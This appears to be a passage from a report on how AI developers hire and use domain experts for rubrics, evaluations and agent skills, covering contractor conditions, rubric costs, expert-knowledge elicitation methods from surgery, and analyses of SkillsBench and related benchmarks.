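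One of the workers, whom Dzieza calls Katya, went to Mercor after AI had automated much of the work in her field, content marketing. She enjoyed writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On a later, nearly identical project, she also had to find requests that the model failed at, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to described demands going up while pay and the time allowed went down. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler described a similar experience in Longreads. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects.

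Much of this instability starts with the AI developers. A developer might find that its model is weak at chemistry, order work from chemists through a supplier, then pause the order to see whether the first batch helped. If it then asks for harder work, each task takes longer and the supplier's original quote is too low, so the supplier cuts pay or tells people to work faster. Contractors earn nothing during the pauses, so suppliers can cheaply keep a surplus of them waiting.

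Mercor also tracked contractors' working time to the second with software called Insightful, and could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Chris, a television producer, turned it off while he read his instructions, and finished the task unpaid when he exceeded the target time. Companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to catch people using AI, which they forbid because they are selling human expertise.

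But tight deadlines give people a reason to use AI. One retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail to answer, and her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned the software off, asked chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

Neither Dzieza nor Fowler measured how these conditions affect the quality of the work, but they could lower it in several ways. A developer paying for an expert's judgement could receive a chatbot's instead, with the same blind spots as the model under test. Unpaid hours make tasks look quicker to write than they are, so the next project's time targets may also be too short. Poor guidance makes rubrics inconsistent. Chris said that when experienced professionals asked how to handle unclear cases, a manager might reply with the words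 "Use your judgment" and a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* set a less sweeping rule on AI. Experts could use it to set up the software environment for a task, but not to come up with the idea or write the reference solution. This protects the parts that depend on the expert while letting AI do some of the tedious work.

Conditions also affect who is willing to take part. A documentary-maker told one of Dzieza's interviewees, "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave." Many people in this position carry on because they need the money. Professionals with a busy practice can refuse, and they often know best how the work is done today. A project that treats its contractors badly may therefore end up with experts who have impressive CVs but left the profession some time ago.

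Some contractors are satisfied. Those interviewed for Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) called the pay excellent, and Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. People who joined Mercor early also told Dzieza that it had treated them well. Their accounts fit Mercor's description of hiring for APEX, a project with 137 experts that it published under its own name. Mercor may have taken much less care with a video-tagging project for thousands of people.

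Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that this is contract work that can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many of the complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. The company told Longreads that it gives as much notice of changes as it can. The website AI Productivity reports that Mercor justified the cut from $21 to $16 by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. These replies explain the cancellations better than the unpaid work. By March 2026, workers had filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor within six months, arguing that it controls them so closely that they should count as employees.

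### What a rubric costs

Scale AI's *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, or about 1.1 hours per criterion and 28 hours per task. The cost depends on who does the work, so the table below applies four hourly rates to those hours. Two are market rates. The other two, $125 and $1,000, are Yang and colleagues' estimates of what lawyers' time is worth, not what anyone was paid.

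| Hourly rate | Cost per criterion | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| $35 (computer scientists on Upwork) | $38 | $970 |
| $125 (lower value for lawyers' time) | $135 | $3,500 |
| $400 (top advertised rate for civil rights attorneys) | $430 | $11,100 |
| $1,000 (higher value for lawyers' time) | $1,080 | $27,700 |

The hours cover more than writing criteria. One person proposed each prompt and its rubric, a second sent them back until they were good enough, and a third made the final changes. Nine people also graded 303 reports against the rubrics so the researchers could check their model graders. Sharma and colleagues don't say how the hours were divided, or whether the total includes this grading. Grading three reports per task required about 7,800 verdicts, which would take 260 hours at two minutes each, or a little under a tenth of the total.

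The higher rates also involve a guess, because the people who worked these hours were not specialist lawyers. A law firm partner might write a criterion faster, or spend longer on exceptions they would have missed. The table covers only payments to experts, so a supplier's fee would be extra.

Rubrics can be much cheaper. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint presentations, required about 150 hours of work on rubrics for 120 tasks. That is 1.25 hours per task, or about $156 at $125 an hour, compared with $3,500 for *ResearchRubrics*. Language models drafted the rubrics, and six people corrected them over two rounds of review.

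Model drafting probably accounts for only part of the difference. Many of the PowerPoint tasks take a person less than five minutes, and software can check some of the results, such as whether the agent changed the wrong slide. The 150 hours also exclude choosing the tasks, which the same six people did by filtering and refining 471 suggestions from a model.

*ProfBench* falls between the two. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, which included writing the prompt, writing about 15 to 60 criteria and grading answers, but apparently not the reviewers' time. At $125 an hour, that comes to $1,250 to $2,500 per task.

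Cost per finished task is a better way to compare projects than cost per criterion, because a longer rubric isn't necessarily a better one. Mercor reduced the average APEX rubric from 29 criteria to 15, partly by removing unnecessary criteria from existing cases. Deleting half the criteria from a finished rubric doubles the cost per criterion, even though the developer has spent nothing more.

Suppose a developer pays experts $125 an hour for 100 tasks that take as long to write and review as those in *ResearchRubrics*. The work would cost about $347,000. If each expert may write only five tasks, the developer needs 20 experts. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video production, screened about 50 candidates to find 20, using portfolios, short interviews and a calibration exercise. Giving all 50 a paid two-hour trial would cost $12,500, less than 4% of the writing and reviewing budget.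 One unsuitable expert who spoiled five tasks would waste more than $17,000, so the trials would pay for themselves if they kept out one such person.

Once agents pass half the tasks, the developer has to replace those tasks. It can reuse the instructions, templates and software but must pay again for writing and review, which costs about $173,000 for 50 tasks. Experts must also do some grading to confirm that the model grader works with the new rubrics. If the original experts have moved on because the project closed between batches, the developer must also pay for trials and training for new ones.

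New tasks may also take longer to write. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, each for a question that the model couldn't answer. By late 2025, the models had improved and he was lucky to manage one. If he worked the same hours for the same pay, each rubric cost three or four times as much as before. With a similar increase, replacing half of the 100 tasks would cost between $520,000 and $690,000, more than the whole original set. A developer could avoid some of this cost by accepting tasks that the current model sometimes passes, which would still show whether a later version had become worse.

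## Getting experts to state what they know

When a developer asks a good expert to write down a procedure, the result usually looks complete, even to the expert, but leaves out much of what the expert does. Researchers have measured these omissions in surgery, where trainees depend on explanations from surgeons who long ago stopped thinking about each step.

### What surgeons leave out

Practice makes a skill automatic. After hundreds of operations, a surgeon no longer decides on each step consciously, and the steps become hard to tell apart in memory. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for separating them, based on structured interviews. An interviewer takes the expert through one piece of work, action by action, and asks what the expert noticed, what they decided and what else they could have done.

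In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, each teaching a junior doctor to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards gave them a second chance to describe the whole procedure. One researcher then went through the film with each surgeon and asked about the surgeon's thinking. The team used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions (the paper gives 14 decisions in places, but its appendix lists 16). They then checked how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

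All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The most thorough named 61% of the steps but explained how to do only 50% of them. The other two explained 30% and 26%. The three covered 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions. These decisions included how hard a doctor can push the instrument without causing harm, which a beginner would badly need to know.

Two later studies had similar results. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covered the cricothyrotomy, an emergency airway cut through the front of the neck. Three surgeons taught it on film, and the researchers interviewed them and three others to build a list of 46 items. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary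 tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Nine described the procedure from memory, five of them with surgical instruments and visual aids available. The tenth, chosen at random, was given the structured interview, which produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the others.

| Procedure | Steps never mentioned | Steps with no explanation of how to do them | Decisions never mentioned |
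|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 39–54% | 50–74% | 57–75% |
| Cricothyrotomy | 51% | 87% | 73% |
| Femoral artery shunt | not reported | not reported | nearly 70% |

These percentages depend on the lists. The colonoscopy study measured the surgeons' teaching against a standard drawn from the same interviews, and a surgeon may have skipped a step because he or she thought it unimportant. The good result for the shunt came from a single surgeon. Sullivan and Clark worked on both studies, so neither study independently confirms the other. Still, the recovered knowledge seems useful. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues found that trainees whose course drew on such interviews scored 17.75 on a 19-point checklist, against 15.14 for a comparison group.

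Surgery is partly manual, and an agent that drafts contracts doesn't need to know about hand movements. The figures for decisions probably apply better to office work, since lawyers and auditors also make many small choices without noticing them.

### How many experts, and how many hours

Interviewing helps, but one expert isn't enough. In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons stated an average of 44% of the 46 items when they described the procedure unprompted, and 66% after the interviewer's questions. The researchers had to get the items each surgeon missed from the others.

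If each expert states a share *s* of the items, and experts forget items independently of each other, then *n* experts together cover

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *s* = 0.66, two experts cover 88% of the list and three cover 96%. With *s* = 0.44, it takes six experts to cover about as much as those three, so good questions halve the number of experts needed. Real coverage will be lower, because experts with similar training tend to forget the same steps, the ones they all do without thinking.

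Practical estimates are close to this. Sullivan and colleagues cite work in other fields suggesting that an analysis needs two to five experts, though they could not say whether that holds for surgery. At the high end, the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide to building tests of surgeons' performance, puts the need at more than 15 experts and three to six months. It allows a team to stop when further interviews add nothing new.

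According to Sullivan and colleagues, a trained analyst needs about 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise; their own analysis took about 30. These totals include transcribing and coding the recordings, so much of the work falls to people who are paid less than a surgeon. For a developer short of experts, the experts' own hours matter most.

Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, kept those hours low. They studied how doctors insert a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. They started from published lists of steps and filmed one doctor performing the procedure on a mannequin. Then they paused the film at each step and asked what had led the doctor to do it, what could happen as a result, what else the doctor might have done, and what other information would have helped. They put similar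 questions to other doctors in a written survey, which 13 qualified respondents completed. Finally, three more doctors checked the combined list while performing the procedure.

The finished list had 29 steps, at least six more than the published lists, and 39 decision points. The survey added no steps, but it supplied most of the decision points. One carefully questioned expert may therefore be enough to establish what people do, but learning why they choose one course over another takes a larger group. The scheduled time came to only four hours across four doctors, with two and a half hours for the interview and under half an hour for each check. The paper surveys took additional time, which the researchers could not measure.

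This shortcut was designed for linear procedures, in which a doctor who gets a bad result usually tries the same step again. Legal or financial advice branches much more, because a client's answer to one question can change all the later questions. A developer in those fields will probably need more than four hours.

### Ways of asking

*A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists observation, thinking aloud, prompted recall and reviews of critical incidents among the ways to collect expert knowledge. Agent developers can also show experts a draft and ask what is wrong with it.

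Asking experts to think aloud while they work shows the order of the work and what they are attending to at each moment. It takes little extra expert time, though somebody has to transcribe and analyse the recording. Talking does not seem to disrupt the work. *Effect of expertise on diagnosis accuracy, non technical skills and thought processes* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no difference in performance between people who thought aloud and people who did not. The bigger problem is that experts leave things out. The colonoscopy surgeons were thinking aloud when they omitted half or more of the explanations, because people can only report the thoughts they are aware of having.

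Interviews about hard past cases reveal the exceptions. In the critical decision method, as Global Cognition describes it, an interviewer asks experienced professionals about some of the toughest challenges they have faced, including how they assessed the situation and made their decisions. Typically the interviewer first establishes a timeline, then returns to each turning point and asks what would have changed the decision. Hard cases are useful because the routine failed, so the expert had to think consciously and is more likely to remember doing so. The method requires an interview and time to analyze it. Experts remember dramatic cases and forget ordinary ones, though, and in hindsight they may describe events as neater than they were.

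To cover ordinary work, an interviewer can supply the case instead. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* showed anaesthesia experts charts of complex but everyday situations, with overlapping tasks and interruptions, and asked for their reflections. Someone must first prepare realistic scenarios, and this study drew them from earlier observation of the same kind of work.

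Observation catches things that experts would never think to report. *Getting inside the expert head* (2018) describes four trauma team leaders who wore eye-tracking glasses while leading ten resuscitations. Afterwards they watched the recordings from their own point of view and explained what they had been thinking, including some thoughts they had not been aware of at the time. These interviews matter because observation alone shows only what a person did and looked at. Observation can also be slow, because the observer has to wait for suitable cases, and these ten took 18 months to collect. A developer interested in office work could record a screen much more easily, but would still have to wait for infrequent tasks such as year-end accounts.

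Experts can criticise a draft quickly, and the builders of expert systems relied heavily on such criticism. It reveals more about the standards for the finished work than about how to produce it. Experts also usually notice errors on the page, such as a wrong deadline, more readily than omissions, such as a missing deadline, so it helps to ask directly what the draft has left out.

### An interview with a copy editor

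An invented example shows how these methods fit together. A newspaper wants an agent to check its reporters' articles, and an experienced copy editor offers a first instruction: "Be careful with quotes." The agent can do very little with this without knowing which changes to a quote would be careless.

The interviewer asks about the last time a quotation caused trouble. The editor remembers a reporter who tidied a councillor's grammar. The councillor released a recording, and the paper had to print a correction. "So we leave the words as they were," she says. The interviewer asks when she last changed a quotation anyway. "This morning. The reporter had typed 'the school principle'. You can't hear a spelling mistake, so that one was ours." The interviewer asks whether she would correct the same mistake in a quotation from the councillor's email. She thinks about it and says no, because then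 the mistake would be his.

The interviewer now brings out three articles that the agent has edited under this rule. In one, the agent has carefully preserved a quotation in which a neighbour names a child whom a court has ordered the press not to identify. "That can't go in," the editor says, "whoever said it." She would take out the name, put a description in its place and tell the paper's lawyer. The rule now reads:

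> Leave the words inside quotation marks as the person said or wrote them, with two exceptions. If the quotation comes from speech, correct the spelling, because any misspelling is the reporter's. If a court order forbids the paper to identify someone named in the quotation, replace the name with a description in square brackets and alert the paper's lawyer.

The editor had known about court orders for years, but she thought of them as a matter of law, and the interviewer had asked about quotations. She mentioned the spelling exception when asked for a past case, and her answer to the question about the email set its limits. The second exception came up only when the agent made a mistake that none of her colleagues would have made.

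### Standards that depend on seeing the work

The editor could have mentioned court orders earlier if somebody had asked the right question. Other standards are harder to get in advance because the expert doesn't have them yet. Shreya Shankar and her colleagues named criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of practitioners who wrote criteria for a language model's outputs and graded those outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen.

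More interviewing beforehand would not produce criteria of that kind. Experts imagining what could go wrong will probably think of the mistakes junior colleagues make, but agents make different ones, such as the carb cycling advice in the study by Szymanski and colleagues. A specification or rubric written entirely before the agent has produced anything is therefore a first draft, even when its author is very good, and the budget needs to include a second round of expert time.

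Drift also creates a problem for scoring. Suppose an expert grades 40 drafts and adds a criterion after the thirtieth. The first 30 scores and the last 10 then reflect different standards, so an apparent change in quality may come only from the new criterion. Because each criterion is a separate statement, the expert can check the first 30 drafts against the new one alone, which would take an hour at two minutes each. If the expert had given only an overall mark out of ten, correcting the early scores would mean rereading all 30 drafts in full.

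An expert's standards can also drop during a review. After a week of mediocre drafts, they may start to pass work they would have rejected on the first day. A dated copy of the criteria, written beforehand, makes this easier to spot because the expert has to explain why they dropped a rule. Mixing a few excellent human examples in with the agent's drafts may also help.

### Collecting knowledge during the work

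If standards emerge when experts respond to actual drafts, a developer can try to collect them while experts and agents work together. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi et al., 2026) describes an agent that does this. In the study, 30 people each completed 20 tasks. Doctoral students in computer science wrote abstracts for research papers, and people with professional or research experience with data turned data into charts.

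The agent drafted a plan and a set of criteria, then produced a first version. The person could change the plan, edit the file directly, send a message or correct the criteria, and the agent would try again. After each round, a language model updated the criteria based on what the person's actions implied. If someone dragged a chart label to a clearer position, for example, the model wrote the rule about labels, and the person could correct it.

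The researchers then scored the agent's first, unaided drafts. Against rubrics that a language model had written from the task description alone, the drafts scored 98.3% in writing and 88.7% in data visualisation. Against the rubrics developed during the sessions, the same drafts scored 82.3% and 66.4%. People went on to revise these drafts, often over several rounds, so the higher scores were too generous.

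The comparison with rubrics written by people alone is more mixed. The evolved rubrics caught 17.9% more failures than the human ones in visualisation, but about as many in writing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the doctoral students were better at writing rubrics, and more motivated to do it well, than the people who made the charts. But the comparison was uneven for both groups, because each person wrote one general set of criteria for all the tasks, while the evolved rubrics were specific to each task. The evolved rubrics also came from corrections to the same drafts they were used to score, which makes low scores likely whether or not the criteria are reasonable.

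Some of what an agent learns this way doesn't belong in a specification for other people. The researchers counted a criterion as shared if more than 60% of the other people's rubrics for the same task covered it. About 68% of the writing criteria and 71% of the visualisation criteria were shared. The rest were personal, such as one expert's liking for numbered points, which another expert avoided. A developer who consults only one expert can't tell the profession's standards from that person's taste.

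An expert's correction to an agent has to outlast the next change in procedure. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose written procedure sets a $250 limit on routine expenses. An agent can turn the procedure into a skill, but somebody has to tell it whether exactly $250 counts as over the limit and how to find the right manager. If these details exist only in the skill, the company loses them when it raises the limit to $300 and regenerates the skill.

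Their system compares the skill before and after a correction to identify what the person added. It proposes business rules and exceptions as changes to the written procedure, which a person can accept or reject. It puts technical details in a separate file, so the procedure stays short enough for employees to read. The agent builds its next skill from both documents. When the researchers revised the procedures in three different ways, the stored knowledge already covered 79.5% of the new gaps.

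Another of their results is weaker than it looks. A language model judged whether the regenerated skills did the same job as the hand-corrected ones, and the share it accepted across eight workflows rose from 12% to 58%. The increase came from giving the judge more information, including the stored knowledge and an extra report from the system. Without the report, the share was 29%. Developers made all the corrections, using sample procedures from the jobs website Indeed, so the method still needs to be tested with practitioners, whose objections are subtler.

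Some professionals already record their judgement as they work. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) turns laboratory notebooks into skills for agents that process experimental data. Notebooks mix firm observations with guesses and ideas for next time. A scientist might write that a signal is invalid from a certain point onward, and elsewhere that a reading may be unreliable. An agent that misses the difference could discard good data because of a tentative note, or keep data that the scientist had firmly rejected.

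A language model first finds the notes that should affect later work and labels each one a fact, a judgement or a suggestion. A "fact" is anything the scientist stated without hedging, so it can still be wrong. An ordinary program then copies each note into the skill with its label and a link to the original passage. By default, the agent responds to a judgement by keeping the data and flagging it for review. Even with a fact, the agent may cut a recording only if the notes give the cutting point and the signal itself supports it.

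Liu and colleagues tested seven arrangements on 48 instrument files from three laboratory sessions, and only their own avoided both acting on uncertain notes and ignoring firm ones. Three sessions is a very small sample, and finding the relevant notes remains difficult. The best model scored 0.737 at this, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But the method needs no interviews, and its practice of labelling how certain each note is would be easy to adopt in them. An interviewer who writes down "check the lease" should also record whether the expert said "always" or "I'd probably".

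### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge suggests an objection to all these methods. If experts rely on particulars they can't identify, better questions will recover only knowledge that was already nearly explicit. The surgical studies can't rule this out, because their lists contain only steps and decisions that somebody managed to state. Knowledge that no surgeon could express would not be counted as an omission, so the true gap may be larger than the reported percentages.

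In those studies, colleagues supplied many of the items an expert left out, so one expert's silence is weak evidence that something can't be stated. An outsider may also be able to describe what the expert can't. Polanyi's subjects could not feel the twitch that silenced the noise, but the experimenters could measure it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' agent turns a person's edit into a written criterion that the person never stated.

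When experts can't explain what they know, a developer can collect examples and judgements instead. An expert who can't say why a paragraph is weak can still rewrite it, reject it or choose the better of two versions. Wang and colleagues found some support for this approach. When their agent learned only from people's messages, its average score rose from 80.8% to 81.9% in writing and from 66.4% to 68.0% in visualisation. When it also learned from their edits and other actions, the scores reached 84.9% and 75.6%. These actions clearly contained information that the messages did not. People may still have been able to put that information into words, since moving a label is often just quicker than describing where it should go.

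A stricter test is to compare an agent that learns from written notes with one that learns directly from examples, and the same study included both. One agent kept notes and procedures in plain text. For the other, the model itself was trained to favour the final version of each piece of work over its own first attempt, so nobody had to say what had improved. If examples conveyed much that words could not, the second agent should have learned things that the first one missed, but the two learned largely the same things. Both learned about 70% to 74% of what people had tried to teach them about writing conventions and terminology, but only 42% to 43% on framing a problem and fitting the text to its context, which call for more judgement.

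This is weak evidence against the value of examples, because 20 tasks per person is a small sample for learning something subtle. The scoring also relied on written rubrics, which only cover improvements that someone has put into words. Experts might have noticed an unstated improvement if they had compared the two agents' work side by side without being told which was which.

The objection is a bigger problem for specifications than for evaluations. An expert can contribute to a test without giving reasons, because a test needs only a dependable verdict. A specification also has to cover new cases, and examples alone don't show where the pattern stops applying. If the copy editor had supplied only twenty corrected quotations, all from speech, an agent could reasonably have concluded that it should correct the spelling in the councillor's email too.

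## Writing an agent's instructions with experts

Once an expert has explained how to do a job, somebody has to decide where each piece of knowledge belongs in the agent's instructions. An agent reads some instructions for every task and others only when they seem relevant, so a good rule in the wrong place may have no effect.

A standing rule applies to everything the agent does. The copy editor's rule about court orders is a good candidate, because a protected name could appear in any article. Standing rules should be few, since the agent has to read all of them even when it is only trimming a headline.

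A written procedure lists the steps of one kind of job in order. Many companies already have procedures for their staff and can turn them into agent skills. O'Reilly's *Agent Skills Work* describes a skill for planning a software team's next stretch of work. The skill includes the team's own rules about how much its members can take on, because any capable agent can draft a plan but can't guess those rules.

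Worked examples are useful for tone, layout and other qualities that experts find easier to show than to describe. The examples should include a case that looks like the others but needs different treatment, such as the misspelling in the councillor's email.

The instructions also need to specify when an agent should stop and ask a person. Experts are well placed to write these conditions because they know which mistakes are hard to undo. An accountant can correct a wrong figure in a draft, but a company may never recover a payment to a criminal.

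### A short skill

The following invented skill is for an agent that processes a company's invoices. It guards against a common fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier and gives the company a different bank account to pay.

> Name: supplier-bank-details
>
> Description: Use when a message or invoice shows new bank details for an existing supplier, even if nobody mentions a change. Do not use for suppliers we have never paid.
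>
> Steps
> 1. Compare the bank details with the supplier's record. If they match, carry on with the invoice.
> 2. If they differ, hold all payments to that supplier.
> 3. Ask a member of the accounts team to phone the supplier, using the number in our record, not the one in the message.
> 4. When your colleague confirms the change in writing, prepare the new record for a second person to approve.
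>
> Exceptions
> - If anyone changed the phone number in our record in the past 90 days, use the previous number.
> - If the supplier is another company in our group, ask the group treasurer instead of phoning.
>
> Stop and ask
> - Alert the finance manager at once if the supplier denies changing its details, or if we have already paid the new account.

A sensible newcomer might have thought of phoning the supplier, but the 90-day exception is more likely to come from someone who has dealt with this fraud and knows that a criminal may change the phone number first and the bank details a few weeks later.

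The description needs as much care as the steps. A fraudulent invoice may list a new account number with no note about the change. If the description covered only suppliers who "ask to change their bank details", the agent could pay that invoice without reading the procedure.

### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) was the first benchmark to measure how much skills help. Its 105 contributors, from universities and companies, submitted 322 tasks. The organisers accepted 86 and could run 84, in 11 domains. In one task, the agent compares hedge funds' investments in two quarters using their official filings. Each task came with the necessary files, one or more skills, a reference solution and a program that checked the agent's output. The agent passed only if its output satisfied every check.

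The researchers tested seven configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it act as an agent. Four used Claude models, two used Gemini models and one used GPT-5.2. Every configuration attempted the tasks both without skills and with the human-written skills, which the researchers call "curated". Five also had a third condition, in which the agent had to write one to five skills of its own before starting the task.

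| Condition | Pass rate, all seven configurations | Pass rate, the five that also wrote their own skills |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 24.3% | 22.3% |
| Curated skills | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| Self-written skills | not tested | 21.0% |

Curated skills helped every configuration, by between 13.6 and 23.3 percentage points. Self-written skills lowered the average by 1.3 points. Comparing their 21.0% with the 24.3% for all seven configurations would exaggerate the loss. Some self-written skills were too vague to help, such as advice to use a particular data-processing library without saying how. On manufacturing and finance tasks, the models often didn't identify the need for specialised knowledge.

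The benefit of curated skills varied by domain, from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn plenty about software in training but much less about procedures such as combining laboratory data from different hospitals. Skills also lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, including a drop of 39.3 points on one that involved merging systems of categories.

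### Do these results show that experts are needed?

Li and colleagues concluded that effective skills require "human-curated domain expertise". Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that good skills written by people helped more than skills the models wrote from memory. They did not compare experts with other human authors or require contributors to be practitioners. Contributors earned co-authorship of the paper, and *SkillsBench Review*, a published critique, argues that this reward appeals far more to graduate students than to working doctors or lawyers.

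The choice of skills and tasks also made a large effect more likely. The researchers rated the quality of public skills and found an average of 6.2 out of 12, while the skills in the benchmark averaged 10.1. They also rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance, so the benchmark will overstate how much skills help in ordinary work, which includes such tasks.

Contributors generally wrote the skills for their own tasks. *SkillsBench Review* found that the skill for the hedge fund task included a script for comparing holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, the quarters used in the task. The script didn't contain the answer, but its author clearly knew what the task was. Under the benchmark's rules, contributors were supposed to write skills independently of the tasks and leave out values taken from them.

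The healthcare result is based on only two tasks, one on laboratory units and one on proteins in cancer cells. Neither requires a judgement about a patient. The benchmark had no legal tasks, and its reliance on automatic checks would have ruled out many of them. In the critique's example, a program can't decide whether an agent has correctly assessed the enforceability of a non-compete clause. SkillsBench therefore provides little evidence about the kind of work where expert judgement might matter most.

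The test of self-written skills was also narrow, because the models had to write their skills before attempting the task, without interviewing a practitioner or learning from failed attempts. A person with no specialist knowledge might do badly under the same conditions. The test didn't measure how well models write instructions when they have better material, which could be another way to save expert hours.

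The paper also contains some careless errors. One diagram swaps the numbers of contributors and submissions and gives the average gain as 12.66 points instead of 16.2. The 16.2 figure is probably correct, because it matches the pass rates in the results table.

### Repeats with newer models

The revised *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks in eight domains and tests 18 configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. The gain is almost the same as in the earlier version, although the agents now do better without skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so the result may not hold for the best agents of December 2026.

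The gains in individual domains were much less stable:

| Domain | Gain in first version (points) | Gain in revised version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 51.9 | no separate domain |
| Manufacturing | 41.9 | 15.7, grouped with energy and other industrial tasks |
| Cybersecurity | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Natural science | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Office work | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| Finance | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| Media production | 13.9 | 24.1 |
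| Mathematics | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| Software engineering | 4.5 | 11.6 |

Both the models and the tasks changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that 79 of the 87 tasks also appeared in an earlier set of 86, but that some had new instructions, skills or files. The table therefore can't show whether newer models need skills more or less in a given field, though it does show that the figure of 51.9 points for healthcare is a poor basis for planning a budget.

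Self-written skills did even worse in the revised version, lowering pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three configurations tested. This time, one session of the agent wrote the skills and a fresh session was supposed to use them. In 10 of 12 runs the researchers examined, the second session never opened the skills, so their content couldn't have affected the result. In another case, the agent spent the whole trial writing the skill and never finished the task.

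One self-written skill contained an unqualified instruction to treat a 3D object's measurements as millimetres, which made the agent's answer for the object's mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well. These cases suggest that much of the loss came from how the test worked, not from the models' lack of knowledge.

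The same skill can also help one agent and hinder another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the 87 tasks with three models, each in three agent programs. On 32 of the tasks, the curated skills improved results for some configurations and worsened them for others. Some agents struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended procedure, so it hindered them. Even when an expert has vouched for a procedure, a trial is needed to show whether a particular agent can follow it.

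### Skills from public libraries

SkillsBench gave agents skills written for the tasks at hand. Studies of skills that people had published for general use found much smaller benefits.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. For each skill, a language model wrote ten programming tasks that the skill should help with, and tests for the finished code. Four configurations attempted every task with and without the skill. On average, the share of tests passed rose only from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it. Four skills clearly helped, two clearly did harm, and the other 92 had no statistically detectable effect. An earlier version of the study covered 49 skills. Of these, 39 produced no gain, and the average improvement was 1.2%.

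Ten jobs per skill is too few to detect a modest benefit, so some of the 92 skills may help slightly. The agents also passed most of the tests without help, which left less room for improvement than in SkillsBench. Still, the agent software loaded each skill explicitly, so the poor results can't be due to agents failing to find the right one.

The most helpful skill covered a library for managing a program's settings. Without the skill, agents used the library in half of their attempts and otherwise wrote their own, less reliable code. With the skill, they always used the library, and the share of tests passed rose from 59.6% to 77.3%.

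Correct advice can do harm, as it did with a skill for automating software builds. One job required four files in a particular folder. The skill's template was suitable except that it specified a different folder. The agent copied the template, including the folder, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%.

Agents that have to find their own skills face a further problem. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, gave agents progressively less help on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved these pass rates:

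| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with others from a public collection | 43.5% |
| A search of about 34,000 public skills plus the curated ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Skills could add 20 points to Claude's score, but they added only three when it had to rely on public skills. The other two models in the study did slightly worse with public skills than with none. Even when Claude was given the curated skills directly, it loaded all of them in only 49% of attempts.

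Liu and colleagues also let agents rewrite the skills they found to suit the task. When the collection included the curated skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. When it didn't, the rate barely changed, from 38.4% to 37.9%, so rewriting didn't make up for the missing knowledge.

A company that writes skills for its own recurring jobs is closer to the top of the table than the bottom, because it knows which skill each job needs. Such a company would probably do better to pay an expert to write a few good skills than to collect hundreds of free ones. But the evidence doesn't show that the author must be an expert. A careful generalist with access to the company's records might write equally good skills.

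A fair test would give the same jobs to experts, generalists and models with research tools, and hide the final tests from all of them. *SkillBuffBench* (November 2026) is a benchmark that uses tasks and skills from domain experts in materials science and biology. Its researchers have so far published only the design, which compares expert skills with no skills and with skills the agent picks from a library, but doesn't compare human authors with each other.

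### What experts should put in

The studies suggest how to use an expert's time well. Skills help when they supply a step the agent would otherwise leave out, so a developer can first run the agent without a skill and show the expert where it went wrong. The expert can then write about those failures instead of explaining the whole job.

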